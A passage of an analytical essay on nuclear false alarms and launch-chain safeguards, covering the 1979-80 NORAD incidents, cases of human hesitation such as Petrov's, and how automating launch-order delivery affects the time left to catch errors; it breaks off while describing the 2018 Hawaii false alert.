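This time all three comparisons correctly indicated a false alarm. The sensors showed no missiles. The posts had different numbers, and NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, never showed any false missiles. The pattern also made no sense, because the counts jumped about and, soon after 02:39, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

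The sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's numbers, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false, according to the Department of Defense. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the error within two or three minutes. The Pentagon told reporters that the alert had lasted three minutes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*. It actually lasted 33 minutes, of which roughly three were spent recognizing the error and the other thirty standing down.

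Some of the forces moved during those thirty minutes. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position near Washington early in the incident, and the Pentagon watch officer told it to hold there, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. Its counterpart in the Pacific took off eleven minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, and stayed in the air for several hours. According to the Department of Defense, Pacific Command launched the plane because a threat assessment conference had begun. The launch followed procedure, since by then nobody at the command posts still believed the missiles were real.

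A well-known story about a telephone call may belong to the same night. In the version told by Robert Gates, a former White House official and later secretary of defense, Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June at least as well. SAC's screen had shown 200 missiles and then 2,020 by 02:31, and Odom later wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night.

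On both dates, officers at the command posts noticed within a few minutes of the first alarm that the sensors showed no missiles. If Gates's account is right, the White House received the missile counts well before it heard of the doubts about them.

### 6 June 1980

After the incident on 3 June, NORAD's technicians installed software to recognize the error if it happened again. They also returned the computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate center's showed 2,020.

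The officers made the same comparisons as on 3 June but reached a formal answer much faster. The Pentagon opened a display conference two minutes after the first false numbers appeared. By Budura's chronology, NORAD issued its formal "no" a minute and a half later, and the conference closed at the four-minute mark. The formal "no" had taken 29 minutes on 3 June. The president's airborne command post did not move this time.

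SAC reacted at least as quickly as before. Within two minutes it had again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone involved knew that the equipment had produced false missile warnings three days earlier. False numbers kept appearing for about ten minutes after the conference closed, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false numbers appeared.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, in addition to the four that Hart and Goldwater counted. This is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, says that the incident stayed below that level. The GAO report also contradicts itself about which of the earlier alerts came from an Oregon radar, which makes its list less reliable.

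### Thirty-three minutes, of which three were checking

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction." They considered starting the bombers' engines prudent because the planes would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and many further steps under senior control remained before a nuclear mission. Brown told Carter on 7 June that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but a week later he was confident that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, however it arose.

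Podvig, who has reconstructed the June incidents from the declassified documents, is less impressed by the officers' performance. He argues that they could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He thinks there should have been no display conference on either day, and he finds no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous, since the officer could have ended the incident far earlier without it. In his view, the checklists had no entry for a screen that nobody trusted, and the officers did not feel able to add one on the spot. The checklist writers had assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that assumption also shaped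 the officers' judgment.

The timeline supports Podvig on the length of the alert. By 02:40 NORAD had reported that its sensors showed nothing and had assessed the information as false, yet the alert continued for another 18 minutes. Officers and technicians spent some of that time looking for the source of the fault, which was useful but no longer had any bearing on whether the country was under attack. Hart and Goldwater may well be right about the duty officer's motive, since a call that includes senior people is one way to get every post to stop. However, the call was a slow way to do that, and it led to a plane taking off.

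Flight times also weaken the case that the conferences were a safeguard. A missile launched from a submarine at 02:25, with the 12-minute flight that Marsh assumed, would have landed at 02:37, two minutes before the first conference opened. The Pentagon's duty officer was not to blame, because missiles had been on the screen there for only two minutes. But if anyone had wanted to launch because of what SAC's screen showed, only the phone call to NORAD and a check of the sensor readings could have exposed the error in time.

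The most important part of Hart and Goldwater's verdict holds despite Podvig's criticism. In all three incidents, people comparing different sources of evidence began to doubt the warning within about three minutes, and nobody took an irreversible step. On Podvig's reading, however, less of the delay deserves credit. On 3 June, about three of the 33 minutes were slack in which someone could have discovered the error. A launch chain without the other thirty minutes would have been just as safe, and perhaps safer, because fewer aircraft would have moved.

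Those three minutes might not be enough on another day. Officers could settle the matter so quickly because the sensors they checked showed no missiles. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objects that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious political crisis, could have made the officers jumpier and led them to launch the bombers or do something worse. Such a coincidence is plausible, since Soviet training launches in March 1980 set off a threat assessment conference of their own. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

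Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Experience can teach a duty officer to doubt the screen, but Brown also feared that people who had been through several false alarms might ignore a real one.

### The repairs

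Most of the repairs dealt with the equipment. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the false attack, it got a test facility outside the mountain so that simulated attacks no longer ran on the live system. According to GAO, the facility cost $16 million. After June 1980, technicians changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like warnings with the numbers set to zero. They also added software to compare each outgoing message with its source data.

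Other changes made it easier for people to compare what they saw. Until June 1980 NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to the other posts, so it gained a display that showed this. The posts also began keeping a secure telephone line open at all times. In a summary attached to Brzezinski (1980), *Missile Warning Incident*, the Pentagon said the line would allow an even faster override of false indications from a computer. The line should have shortened the time officers needed to find an error, and it did not slow them down.

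NORAD also put a person into a step that had been automatic. In November 1979 the computer was designed to send warnings to the other posts by itself, and it sent the false attack warning that way. GAO reports that by 1981 NORAD's commander in chief released all outgoing warning messages.

The most important new check was at SAC. Before June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Brown explained the reason to Carter on 13 June. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where an attack on their bases could not destroy them. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them off the ground in time. Brown wrote that a "necessary consequence" was that their alert status had to rise on any warning, however unlikely it might later seem.

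The Joint Chiefs were already changing that rule. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), they sent out new warning procedures on 12 June, and their director of operations went through them with the commands by telephone the next day. The government still withheld the passage summarizing the procedures when it released that memo in January 2025, but other documents describe them. Orders of 12 and 27 June told commands not to raise their readiness or move forces on computer-generated data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. By Budura's summary in July, SAC would not act until NORAD had stated enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer "under most conditions" now had to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's data before alerting the crews.

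This verification step was deliberately added after two incidents had shown that it was missing. It may have added almost no time. Both sets of data were already in front of the duty officer, and according to Hart and Goldwater, SAC had phoned NORAD on 3 June before ordering the crews to their planes. NORAD said it had no sign of a launch, but SAC sounded the alarm anyway because its instructions did not make the alarm depend on NORAD's answer.

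## Hesitation: people who did not pass a message on

Hesitation depends on the person, who goes beyond the rules and sometimes breaks them, whereas a verification step is part of the job that whoever is on shift carries out. It would have been hesitation, for example, if Strategic Air Command's duty officer had held off alerting the bomber crews on 3 June 1980 despite the instructions.

People who doubt a warning need different information from people who doubt an order. Someone who doubts a warning wants to know whether missiles are flying, and will find out from the sensors, or by waiting, within about half an hour. Someone who doubts an order may accept that it is genuine but still wonder whether the president is sane or has a good reason for it. The codes in the message can't resolve that doubt, and waiting may not either.

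### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the control center for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. An alarm sounded and his console showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the sun. High clouds over the missile fields probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The satellite, the base and the sun line up this way only near an equinox.

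Petrov checked the warning against computer readings from other satellites, which matched it, but bad weather ruled out a visual check, according to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he thought a rating that high was technically impossible under those conditions. He also expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, from more than one base. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* estimates that he then had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right.

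His report counts as hesitation because the checks had mostly supported the warning. At even odds, he was choosing which mistake he would rather make. One of his reasons, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, was weaker than it sounds. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) reports that US war plans had included small nuclear strikes, some of them first strikes, since the mid-1970s.

Accounts differ on what Petrov's report prevented. In the popular version, he alone kept a computer error from causing a Soviet launch. A news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database says he never told his superiors about the alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in one passage that the procedures called for him to report an attack, and in another that they called for him to recommend launching missiles.

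Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig's research site, gives Petrov a much less solitary role in the decision. Once the computer had classified the signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain automatically, and Petrov told the next command center that he judged it false. Above him, the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff each had a command center that would have assessed the alarm. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff and the political leadership could have issued a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to retaliate. Podvig writes that they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, since the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone, especially one from satellites only.

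Podvig's account is the more convincing. It fits the way Soviet forces were organized, and it would explain why, in Petrov's recollection, the General Staff seems to have been phoning him for more information. Petrov's report could still have mattered. Podvig says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. Confirmation might have led to the preliminary command, which would have readied forces to retaliate and made a second error more dangerous. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise strike that month.

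If the alarm did go up the chain automatically, though, Petrov added his judgment to the message without stopping or slowing it. According to Podvig, the system's designers had been proud of leaving that judgment to computers. The case is therefore better evidence for keeping a sceptical engineer close to the sensors than for a slow chain.

Petrov had some unplanned time to think, since he recalled that no rule limited how long officers could take before they reported a strike, although they knew that "every second of procrastination took away valuable time". Within a year, the Soviet Union had apparently added a planned check that did not depend on who was on duty, by assigning another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms on both at once.

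Nearly all the details of the alarm come from memory. The public learned of it only in the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general, mentioned it in his memoirs, and most of the other details come from interviews that Petrov gave years later. One interview gives the reliability rating as two, while Chatham House's case study gives it as three. A semi-official Russian history confirms a serious false alarm but dates it to July 1983. The account of what Petrov was thinking relies on his own word, which Podvig sees no reason to doubt.

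### The Penkovsky signal, November 1962

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, spied for the United States and Britain. The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Saved The World—Then Tried To Destroy It*, by the journalist Jeremy Duns, describes the signal Penkovsky was to use if he learned of an imminent Soviet attack and had no time to leave details. He would phone a Moscow number, blow three times into the mouthpiece and hang up. He had one number for the CIA and another for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

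Both phones rang on 2 November 1962. The Cuban missile crisis was nearly over, but US and British forces were still on raised alert. Soviet police had arrested Penkovsky eleven days earlier. Both men who answered were sceptical. Gervase Cowell, who ran MI6's Moscow station, told neither his ambassador nor London, although procedure required him to report the call. Hugh Montgomery, the CIA's deputy chief in Moscow, drove to the US embassy and sent an urgent cable saying the warning signal had come. The CIA then sent an officer, Richard Jacob, to check the hiding place where Penkovsky might have left more information, and the KGB arrested Jacob there.

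This is the nearest thing in the record to a controlled comparison. Cowell and Montgomery received the same false warning on the same day, and only Montgomery passed it on. Gerry Warner, a former deputy chief of MI6, later said that if Cowell had told anyone, he might have started "the most enormous panic". But there was no panic when Montgomery told his superiors. They treated the signal as something to check, and one of their officers was exposed as a result. Cowell read the situation correctly, but it is hard to argue that his silence prevented a war, since the American report didn't come close to causing one.

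The story is also thinly documented. MI6 has released no files on the operation. On Cowell's silence, Duns quotes a 2012 BBC interview with Warner. *Too Close for Comfort* cites earlier accounts, including Peter Hennessy's *The Secret State* (2010), but lists the incident under 22 November. An unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare describes silent calls and a chalk mark on a telephone pole instead of three breaths. It also quotes a CIA case officer who remembered no sign before Jacob's arrest that the KGB had caught Penkovsky. Duns suspects that Penkovsky gave his captors the signal without telling them what it meant, hoping to provoke a war. Spyscape's *Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes a similar theory to a CIA historian named Fischer.

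An earlier call shows that an officer can doubt a message and still pass it on. In October 1961 the phone of Felicity Stuart, an MI6 cipher clerk in Moscow, rang twice and stopped. Three rings would have meant that Penkovsky was about to travel to the West. She was not certain this was the signal, but she telegraphed London about it the next morning, and London probably decided it was a mistake. Petrov also left the decision to his superiors, but he had far less time, and he told them he thought the alarm was false.

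### The broadcast of 20 February 1971

The Emergency Broadcast System was designed to let a US president address the country over every radio and television station. NORAD's complex in Cheyenne Mountain sent the stations a routine test on Saturday mornings. On 20 February 1971 an operator put in the wrong tape, and the stations' teleprinters printed an alert for a real emergency. According to *1971 EBS False Alarm* (2021), station staff tore open a sealed envelope and found that the day's code word matched the one in the message, "hatefulness". They were then supposed to stop their normal programs and wait for information about the attack. The standard message, in procedures held by the Ford Presidential Library, tells "all stations" to follow their emergency checklist and says that the president will speak shortly.

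Many stations continued their programs. According to *The national emergency that wasn't*, many others interrupted theirs, and the correction came within an hour.

The stations were in a position similar to that of a missile crew. They had received an authentic but mistaken message, and their code could confirm only that it was authentic. The message also arrived just when they were expecting a test, a clue that a missile crew would probably lack. But the broadcasts alone can't show which stations hesitated, because staff who kept playing records might have doubted the message, missed it, or not known what to do with it.

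This was hardly a safety margin, because in a real attack the same behavior would have left much of the public without a warning. Officials responded to the uproar by changing the wording and conduct of the tests, according to Blakemore in History.com.

### Doubts about an order

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a US president ordered a nuclear strike and someone down the chain held the order back. The two most dramatic stories of men resisting a launch, from the Soviet submarine B-59 and from US missile crews on Okinawa in 1962, are contested. The better-documented cases concern lesser orders, or precautions against an order that never came.

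One of these precautions dates from 1974, during the last days of the Watergate scandal, when President Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and his aides feared that he was becoming unstable. According to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016), the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, told the military to refer any emergency orders, especially nuclear ones, to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The report calls this "a completely extralegal order".

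The evidence for Schlesinger's instruction is later testimony and reporting, and no written order has been published. Time says only that he "reportedly" gave it. Blair, who was on duty in a Minuteman launch center in Montana in October 1973, seems to date it before then. Nixon never gave an order that would have tested the instruction, so nobody knows whether an officer receiving such an order would have phoned Schlesinger first.

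That phone call would have been essential because, by Blair's account, the secretary of defense has no formal part in authorizing a launch order and might learn of it too late to do anything. An informal instruction like Schlesinger's therefore adds one relay to the chain, a person who is expected to hesitate.

Officials who are willing to check a president informally may also be willing to act without one. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* praises Schlesinger's instruction as a "loyal act of disloyalty", but Blair says that in October 1973 Schlesinger, Kissinger and two colleagues put US nuclear forces on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis while Nixon was asleep.

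Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a similar precaution on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had phoned him to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. In their book *Peril*, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command center, told them to involve him if any such order came, and had each confirm it aloud.

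Milley gave the Senate a milder account that September. He testified that he had reviewed the existing procedures with his staff, had told the acting secretary of defense about Pelosi's call, and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. His testimony puts the meeting on the public record, so this case is much better documented than Schlesinger's. The disagreement is over whether he added a condition or reminded people of an existing one. An order would have been valid without him. According to Blair, the chairman joins the president's conference call only if he gets on the line in time, and then listens unless the president asks for his view.

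Delay had failed to stop an earlier order from Nixon. He wanted a nuclear alert to intimidate Moscow, and his first secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, tried to ignore the order, making excuses about exercises and readiness and hoping that Nixon would forget. Nixon persisted, the bombers flew, and Sagan found that a B-52 carrying thermonuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident. Waiting could not have exposed the order as an error, because Nixon meant it.

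Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman launch officer in late 1973 when he asked how he could know that an order to fire his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and discharged him in 1975. Hering had never received a launch order, and he had not refused anything. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was worrying about the same question at around the same time.

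### Why the known cases look so good

In all the nuclear cases above, the people who doubted a warning were right. This is very weak evidence that they had good judgment, because every warning of a nuclear attack on either superpower has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without checking would also have been right every time.

Hesitation can fail when the attack is real. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. The planes were Japanese, and within an hour they were bombing Pearl Harbor. The lieutenant's reasoning was no worse than Petrov's, since both men had an innocent explanation that fitted what they knew, but the lieutenant's was wrong.

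Most collections of nuclear near misses also omit cases in which nobody hesitated. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Chatham House's case study recounts that controllers had been tracking a US reconnaissance plane, lost it, and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported seeing flashing lights, but this worried nobody on the ground. He then obeyed an order to fire, and 269 people died. A study of people who stopped at the last moment would leave him out, although he served in the same armed forces as Petrov and his order, like Petrov's alarm that same month, came from a mistaken identification.

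More often, someone passes on a false message and the next person catches it, as happened with Montgomery's cable and the false warnings of 1980. People retell these cases less often because they are less dramatic, but they suggest that hesitation was rarely the only safeguard. The record may also omit cases of hesitation, since someone who quietly ignored a message and turned out to be right had little reason to report it. *Too Close for Comfort* warns that the known incidents could be the visible part of "a much larger iceberg".

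Petrov was also on duty by chance, covering for a sick colleague, and another officer might have confirmed the attack. Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and Blair, who knew him slightly, believed that he "had not been trained and conditioned" to accept a computer's assessment as final.

### Would the crews comply?

Armed forces try to keep people like Hering from getting launch keys. At the end of Blair's training in the early 1970s, instructors told his class that willingness to turn the keys was crucial to deterrence, and the trainees signed documents professing "unreserved willingness" to do so. A typical launch officer then carried out hundreds of mock launches over several years. Blair and his crewmate practised launch on warning until they could do it by heart, within one to two minutes of receiving the order.

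Blair also writes that, in the two most frightening US false alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three and immediately lost their jobs. He gives no source for this. If it is true, the Air Force punished some of the people who found the error for taking too long to find it.

Very little evidence exists on how often crews would obey a real order. Drills show that they can carry out the procedure quickly, but a crew that knows it is in a drill has no reason to refuse. The best-known surprise test is a fictional one in the opening of the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which many officers do not turn their keys. No published study appears to have tested real crews with an order they believed was genuine.

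In October 1973, Blair received an emergency order to prepare to fire. He and his crewmate took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. He recalls briefly wondering about Nixon's state of mind, but nothing in his account suggests that either of them considered refusing.

The military's screening of its personnel also doesn't show how many were unwilling to pass a message on, because it identified people who were unfit. About 120,000 members of the US forces worked directly with nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1977, according to *Too Close for Comfort*, and over the years the services removed many people for drinking, drug use or delinquency.

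Outward obedience can also be misleading, so a count of compliant officers may include some who were only acting willing. During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikolai Shumkov, captain of the Soviet submarine B-130, ordered his torpedoes readied as if he meant to use them, mainly because he feared that the political officer on board would report any reluctance.

For US land-based missiles, even a high rate of refusal would be unlikely to stop a launch. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch the missiles, so at least four would have to refuse to prevent it. If each crew independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, the launch would fail less than 1% of the time. If each had an even chance, it would still go ahead about 81% of the time. The refusal rate would have to reach nearly 70% before the launch was more likely to fail than to go ahead.

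The crews' decisions might not be independent. A strange order on a quiet day could make all five suspicious, which would greatly improve the odds of stopping it. In a tense week, all five would be more likely to turn their keys, because they would have had the same training and received the same alert message.

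## Automating the delivery of launch orders

An officer who doubts a launch order can act on that doubt only while people are handling the order, and engineers have steadily shortened that time since the 1960s. Staff in a command center compose the message, a network carries it to the crew's receiving equipment, and the crew decodes and authenticates it. Machines took over most of the carrying and receiving decades before anyone proposed using artificial intelligence in the launch chain.

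### From voice lines to computer networks

Around 1960, Strategic Air Command (SAC) reached its bases mainly by voice. An Air Force history published by the US Department of Defense describes an alert line from SAC's underground control center in Nebraska to the control rooms at all its bases, along with long-range radio, telephones, and teletype machines for printed information. To send an order over a voice line, one person reads it aloud and someone at each base writes it down.

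General Curtis LeMay, SAC's commander, saw the need for a better system in 1956. The resulting project, 465L, gave SAC a computer system in the 1960s that could transmit, process and display information for its scattered forces, according to *Strategic Automated Command Control System*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Machines now did much of the copying and forwarding, while people still decided what to send and acted on what arrived. FAS gives no delivery times for 465L, so the time it saved is unknown.

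Its successor, the SAC Digital Network, entered service in 1988 and cost nearly $1 billion. It had a published requirement to deliver an emergency action message from end to end within 15 seconds. The network later became known as SACCS, and in 1999 FAS still described it as the primary network for sending these messages to commanders in the field. Blair's schedule allows five minutes between the president's decision and the first launch. If the network meets its requirement, a faster one would save at most 15 seconds, or a twentieth of that time.

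According to FAS, the Air Force installed terminals called DIRECT in the strategic command centers so that staff could enter orders to the forces faster and more accurately. The terminals replaced the Improved Emergency Message Automated Transmission System, so sending the messages was evidently already partly automated. Someone still has to hear the president's choice, verify the president's identity and check that the message matches the choice.

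Automation also reduced the number of people who see or hear an order in transit. Everyone on a voice line hears the order and can ask a question, but a computer can forward a coded message without showing it to anyone. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines slack as "time, visibility, and opportunity for human intervention". Because this definition covers more than time, a faster network removes some slack even if it saves only a trivial number of seconds.

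### The launch-center consoles of the 1990s

The National Park Service describes the older procedure at Delta One, a preserved Minuteman launch center. An alarm sounded, and the two officers heard a coded message over a speaker. After verifying it, they unlocked a small red safe, took out two keys, put them into separate consoles, strapped themselves into their chairs and began the countdown. Printed messages came by teletype. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman missile website, calls them "notoriously smudged and unreadable".

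By the end of July 1996, the Air Force had installed new REACT consoles at all its active missile wings. According to FAS's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, one half of the console gathers messages from SACCS, two satellite links and a low-frequency radio, processes the emergency action messages and passes instructions to the other half, which controls the missiles. Officers who used to sit 12 feet apart now sit side by side and read messages on screens in a format much like email.

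The crew still has to authenticate the order, and one person still cannot launch a missile. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* describes REACT as faster than older systems but still requiring two operators. Automation therefore took over collecting and processing messages, where a tired or hurried person mostly adds errors, and left the codes and keys to the crew.

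Nearly all the published time savings are in retargeting, or assigning missiles new targets. FAS says retargeting tasks that used to take 30 or 40 minutes now take a few. According to the Minuteman website, the time to retarget the whole force fell from about 20 hours to less than 10. Neither source gives a figure for how much sooner a crew can read and authenticate a launch order.

### The equipment now being replaced

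SACCS is still in use. In 2019 it moved from 8-inch floppy disks to solid-state storage, Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. Ground terminals called Global ASNT carry emergency action messages to bomber, tanker and reconnaissance aircraft bases, according to Armada International's *Emergency Calls*.

Larger replacements are under way. Cortino and Murphy list these for the delivery of orders:

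- The Navy expects a new aircraft, the E-130J, to take over from the E-6B in the late 2020s and relay orders to submarines.
- The Air Force is replacing the equipment that lets an airborne crew launch land-based missiles, and the new version will also work with Sentinel, the missile due to start replacing Minuteman in 2029.
- The Space Force is developing satellites called Evolved Strategic Satcom to replace the ones that now carry protected messages.

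These programs are mainly meant to keep a path open during an attack. The new satellites come closest to automating a further step. Hays writes that their design allows machine learning to be added later, for example to manage communications as conditions change and to detect anomalies automatically. Software that chose a message's route would replace some work by communications staff but would not need to read the order or decide whether to obey it.

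New equipment can also introduce new faults. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon is moving these communications onto internet-like networks and digital services that it may not have tested for every kind of damage.

### What is left of the five minutes

If the network takes 15 seconds, people and launch equipment account for nearly all of Blair's five minutes, with about three minutes spent at the Pentagon and two in the launch centers.

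A terminal that turned the president's choice directly into a finished message might save two of the Pentagon's three minutes. The Pentagon's step may already be shorter than that, since Knight-Boyle thinks it can send the order within one minute. To save the crews' two minutes as well, the United States would have to give up human authentication and the two-person launch, and nothing on Cortino and Murphy's list would do that. Congress stated in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by Hays, that artificial intelligence should not compromise the validation of orders or "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution".

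Automation could therefore plausibly remove about two more minutes of human time, most of it spent by the staff who compose the message. How useful those minutes are depends on the kind of error.

Staff can most easily catch a mistake in the message, such as the wrong strike plan or a practice order in place of a real one, before sending it, because they have just heard what the president said and can compare it with what is on the screen. Once the message leaves with valid codes, the crews have nothing to compare it with. This check requires a second person, but it takes seconds rather than two minutes.

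A false warning is much harder to catch at this stage. By minute 17 the satellites and radars have both reported and no further sensor report is due, so somebody would have to notice a fault that everyone had missed. But the Pentagon's command center also runs the warning conference, so if NORAD withdrew its assessment at minute 18, the people holding the unsent message would be among the first to know. If a machine had already sent the order, they would need to get a second message to every crew.

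That message would have to arrive before the land-based missiles left their silos. Submarines and bombers respond so much more slowly that a difference of a minute or two in delivery time hardly affects the chance of catching an error.

### The case for faster delivery

The best argument for automating delivery is that it gives more time to the leader, who can use it much better than a message clerk can. Suppose the missiles must leave by minute 22 or be destroyed. If delivery takes three minutes instead of five, the president can decide as late as minute 19 instead of minute 17, which extends Blair's seven minutes of deliberation to nine. Marsh found that the president would have three minutes at best in an attack by nearby submarines, so two more would be a very large gain.

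Launch orders can be delivered faster without reducing human control. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used properly, can give leaders more time in a crisis, convey their wishes quickly and help ensure that crews carry out launch orders faithfully. Faithful delivery also matters for safety, because an order for a limited strike must reach crews unchanged. A person copying letters from a noisy radio or an unclear printout can get one wrong. The codes would probably stop a corrupted order from launching anything, but the crew would then have to wait for a repeat while enemy warheads were on the way.

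Reliable delivery may also reduce the pressure on the president. A leader who expects communications to fail once warheads start landing has a reason to give the order before then. If the new aircraft and satellites make it likely that an order will still reach the submarines afterwards, the president has less reason to hurry and can wait to see whether the attack is real. The equipment would then add far more time than the two minutes at stake in composing a message. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect states to accept riskier automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate.

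The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) required improvements to the system to ensure both "adequate conferencing" and timely delivery of orders, and to ensure that the forces take no action the president did not intend. But engineers can test whether a network meets a 15-second limit much more easily than whether a conference was adequate.

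### Where the saved time goes

Faster delivery of launch orders may not give the president more time to deliberate, because new weapons could shorten the warning. Cortino and Murphy expect weapons such as Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that is hard to track, to greatly reduce the time for a decision. If the warning comes two minutes later and delivery takes two minutes less, the president has the same time to decide as before. This is a weak objection to automation, though, because with slower delivery the president would have two minutes less.

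Pressure to act sooner is a more serious problem. The president gets the extra time only by waiting until the new deadline, and officers briefing a frightened leader may not recommend waiting until the last possible moment. Some participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation seemed to choose a strike just to get the decision over with. A president who did the same would still decide at minute 17, and the missiles would leave at minute 20.

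REACT saved hours in retargeting Minuteman missiles, and its history offers some evidence that military organizations use saved time for new missions. Its designers wanted crews to be able to aim at Soviet missiles that moved by rail and road. According to *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, the consoles allowed nearly continuous retargeting, so crews could shift missiles from one target to the next over days or weeks, like conventional artillery. Retargeting is a different task from delivering an order, so this does not prove that minutes saved in delivery would also go to new missions, but it is a reason not to assume that they would give the president more time to decide.

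The speed of a cancellation also affects whether faster delivery makes an error harder to stop. In the wording Hays quotes, Strategic Command's commitment to keep a human in the loop also covers presidential decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so a cancellation would probably need the president, a second message and another check by the crews. The table below assumes that automation shortens delivery by two minutes. It shows the latest minute at which someone could discover the error and still stop the land-based missiles, for cancellations that take three minutes and one minute.

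| | President decides | Missiles leave | Latest discovery, three-minute cancellation | Latest discovery, one-minute cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's schedule | 17 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| Faster delivery, president waits | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| Faster delivery, president does not wait | 17 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

If the president waits, faster delivery does no harm and gives the president two more minutes to think. Otherwise, people lose two minutes in which they could have found the error. When the cancellation also takes three minutes, they would have to find the error at the moment of the decision, and the post-decision delay provides no protection. In this example, a quick cancellation can make up for a president who does not wait, because the error can then be found as late as minute 19, the same as on Blair's schedule with a slow cancellation.

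Public sources contain much more about sending launch orders than about cancelling them. A cancellation would presumably use the same networks and could cross them in seconds, but people would first have to agree that it was needed and write it. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes one official measure, the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. This measure covers only the launch, not a cancellation.

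### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

A false missile alert in Hawaii shows how much the two speeds can differ when an organization has prepared only to send. The alert went to phones, televisions and radios across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating that this was not a drill. Seventeen days after the alert, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

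The night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had decided to run a surprise missile drill during the 8 a.m. shift change. The day supervisor misunderstood who the drill was for and was not in the right place to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift, posing as US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

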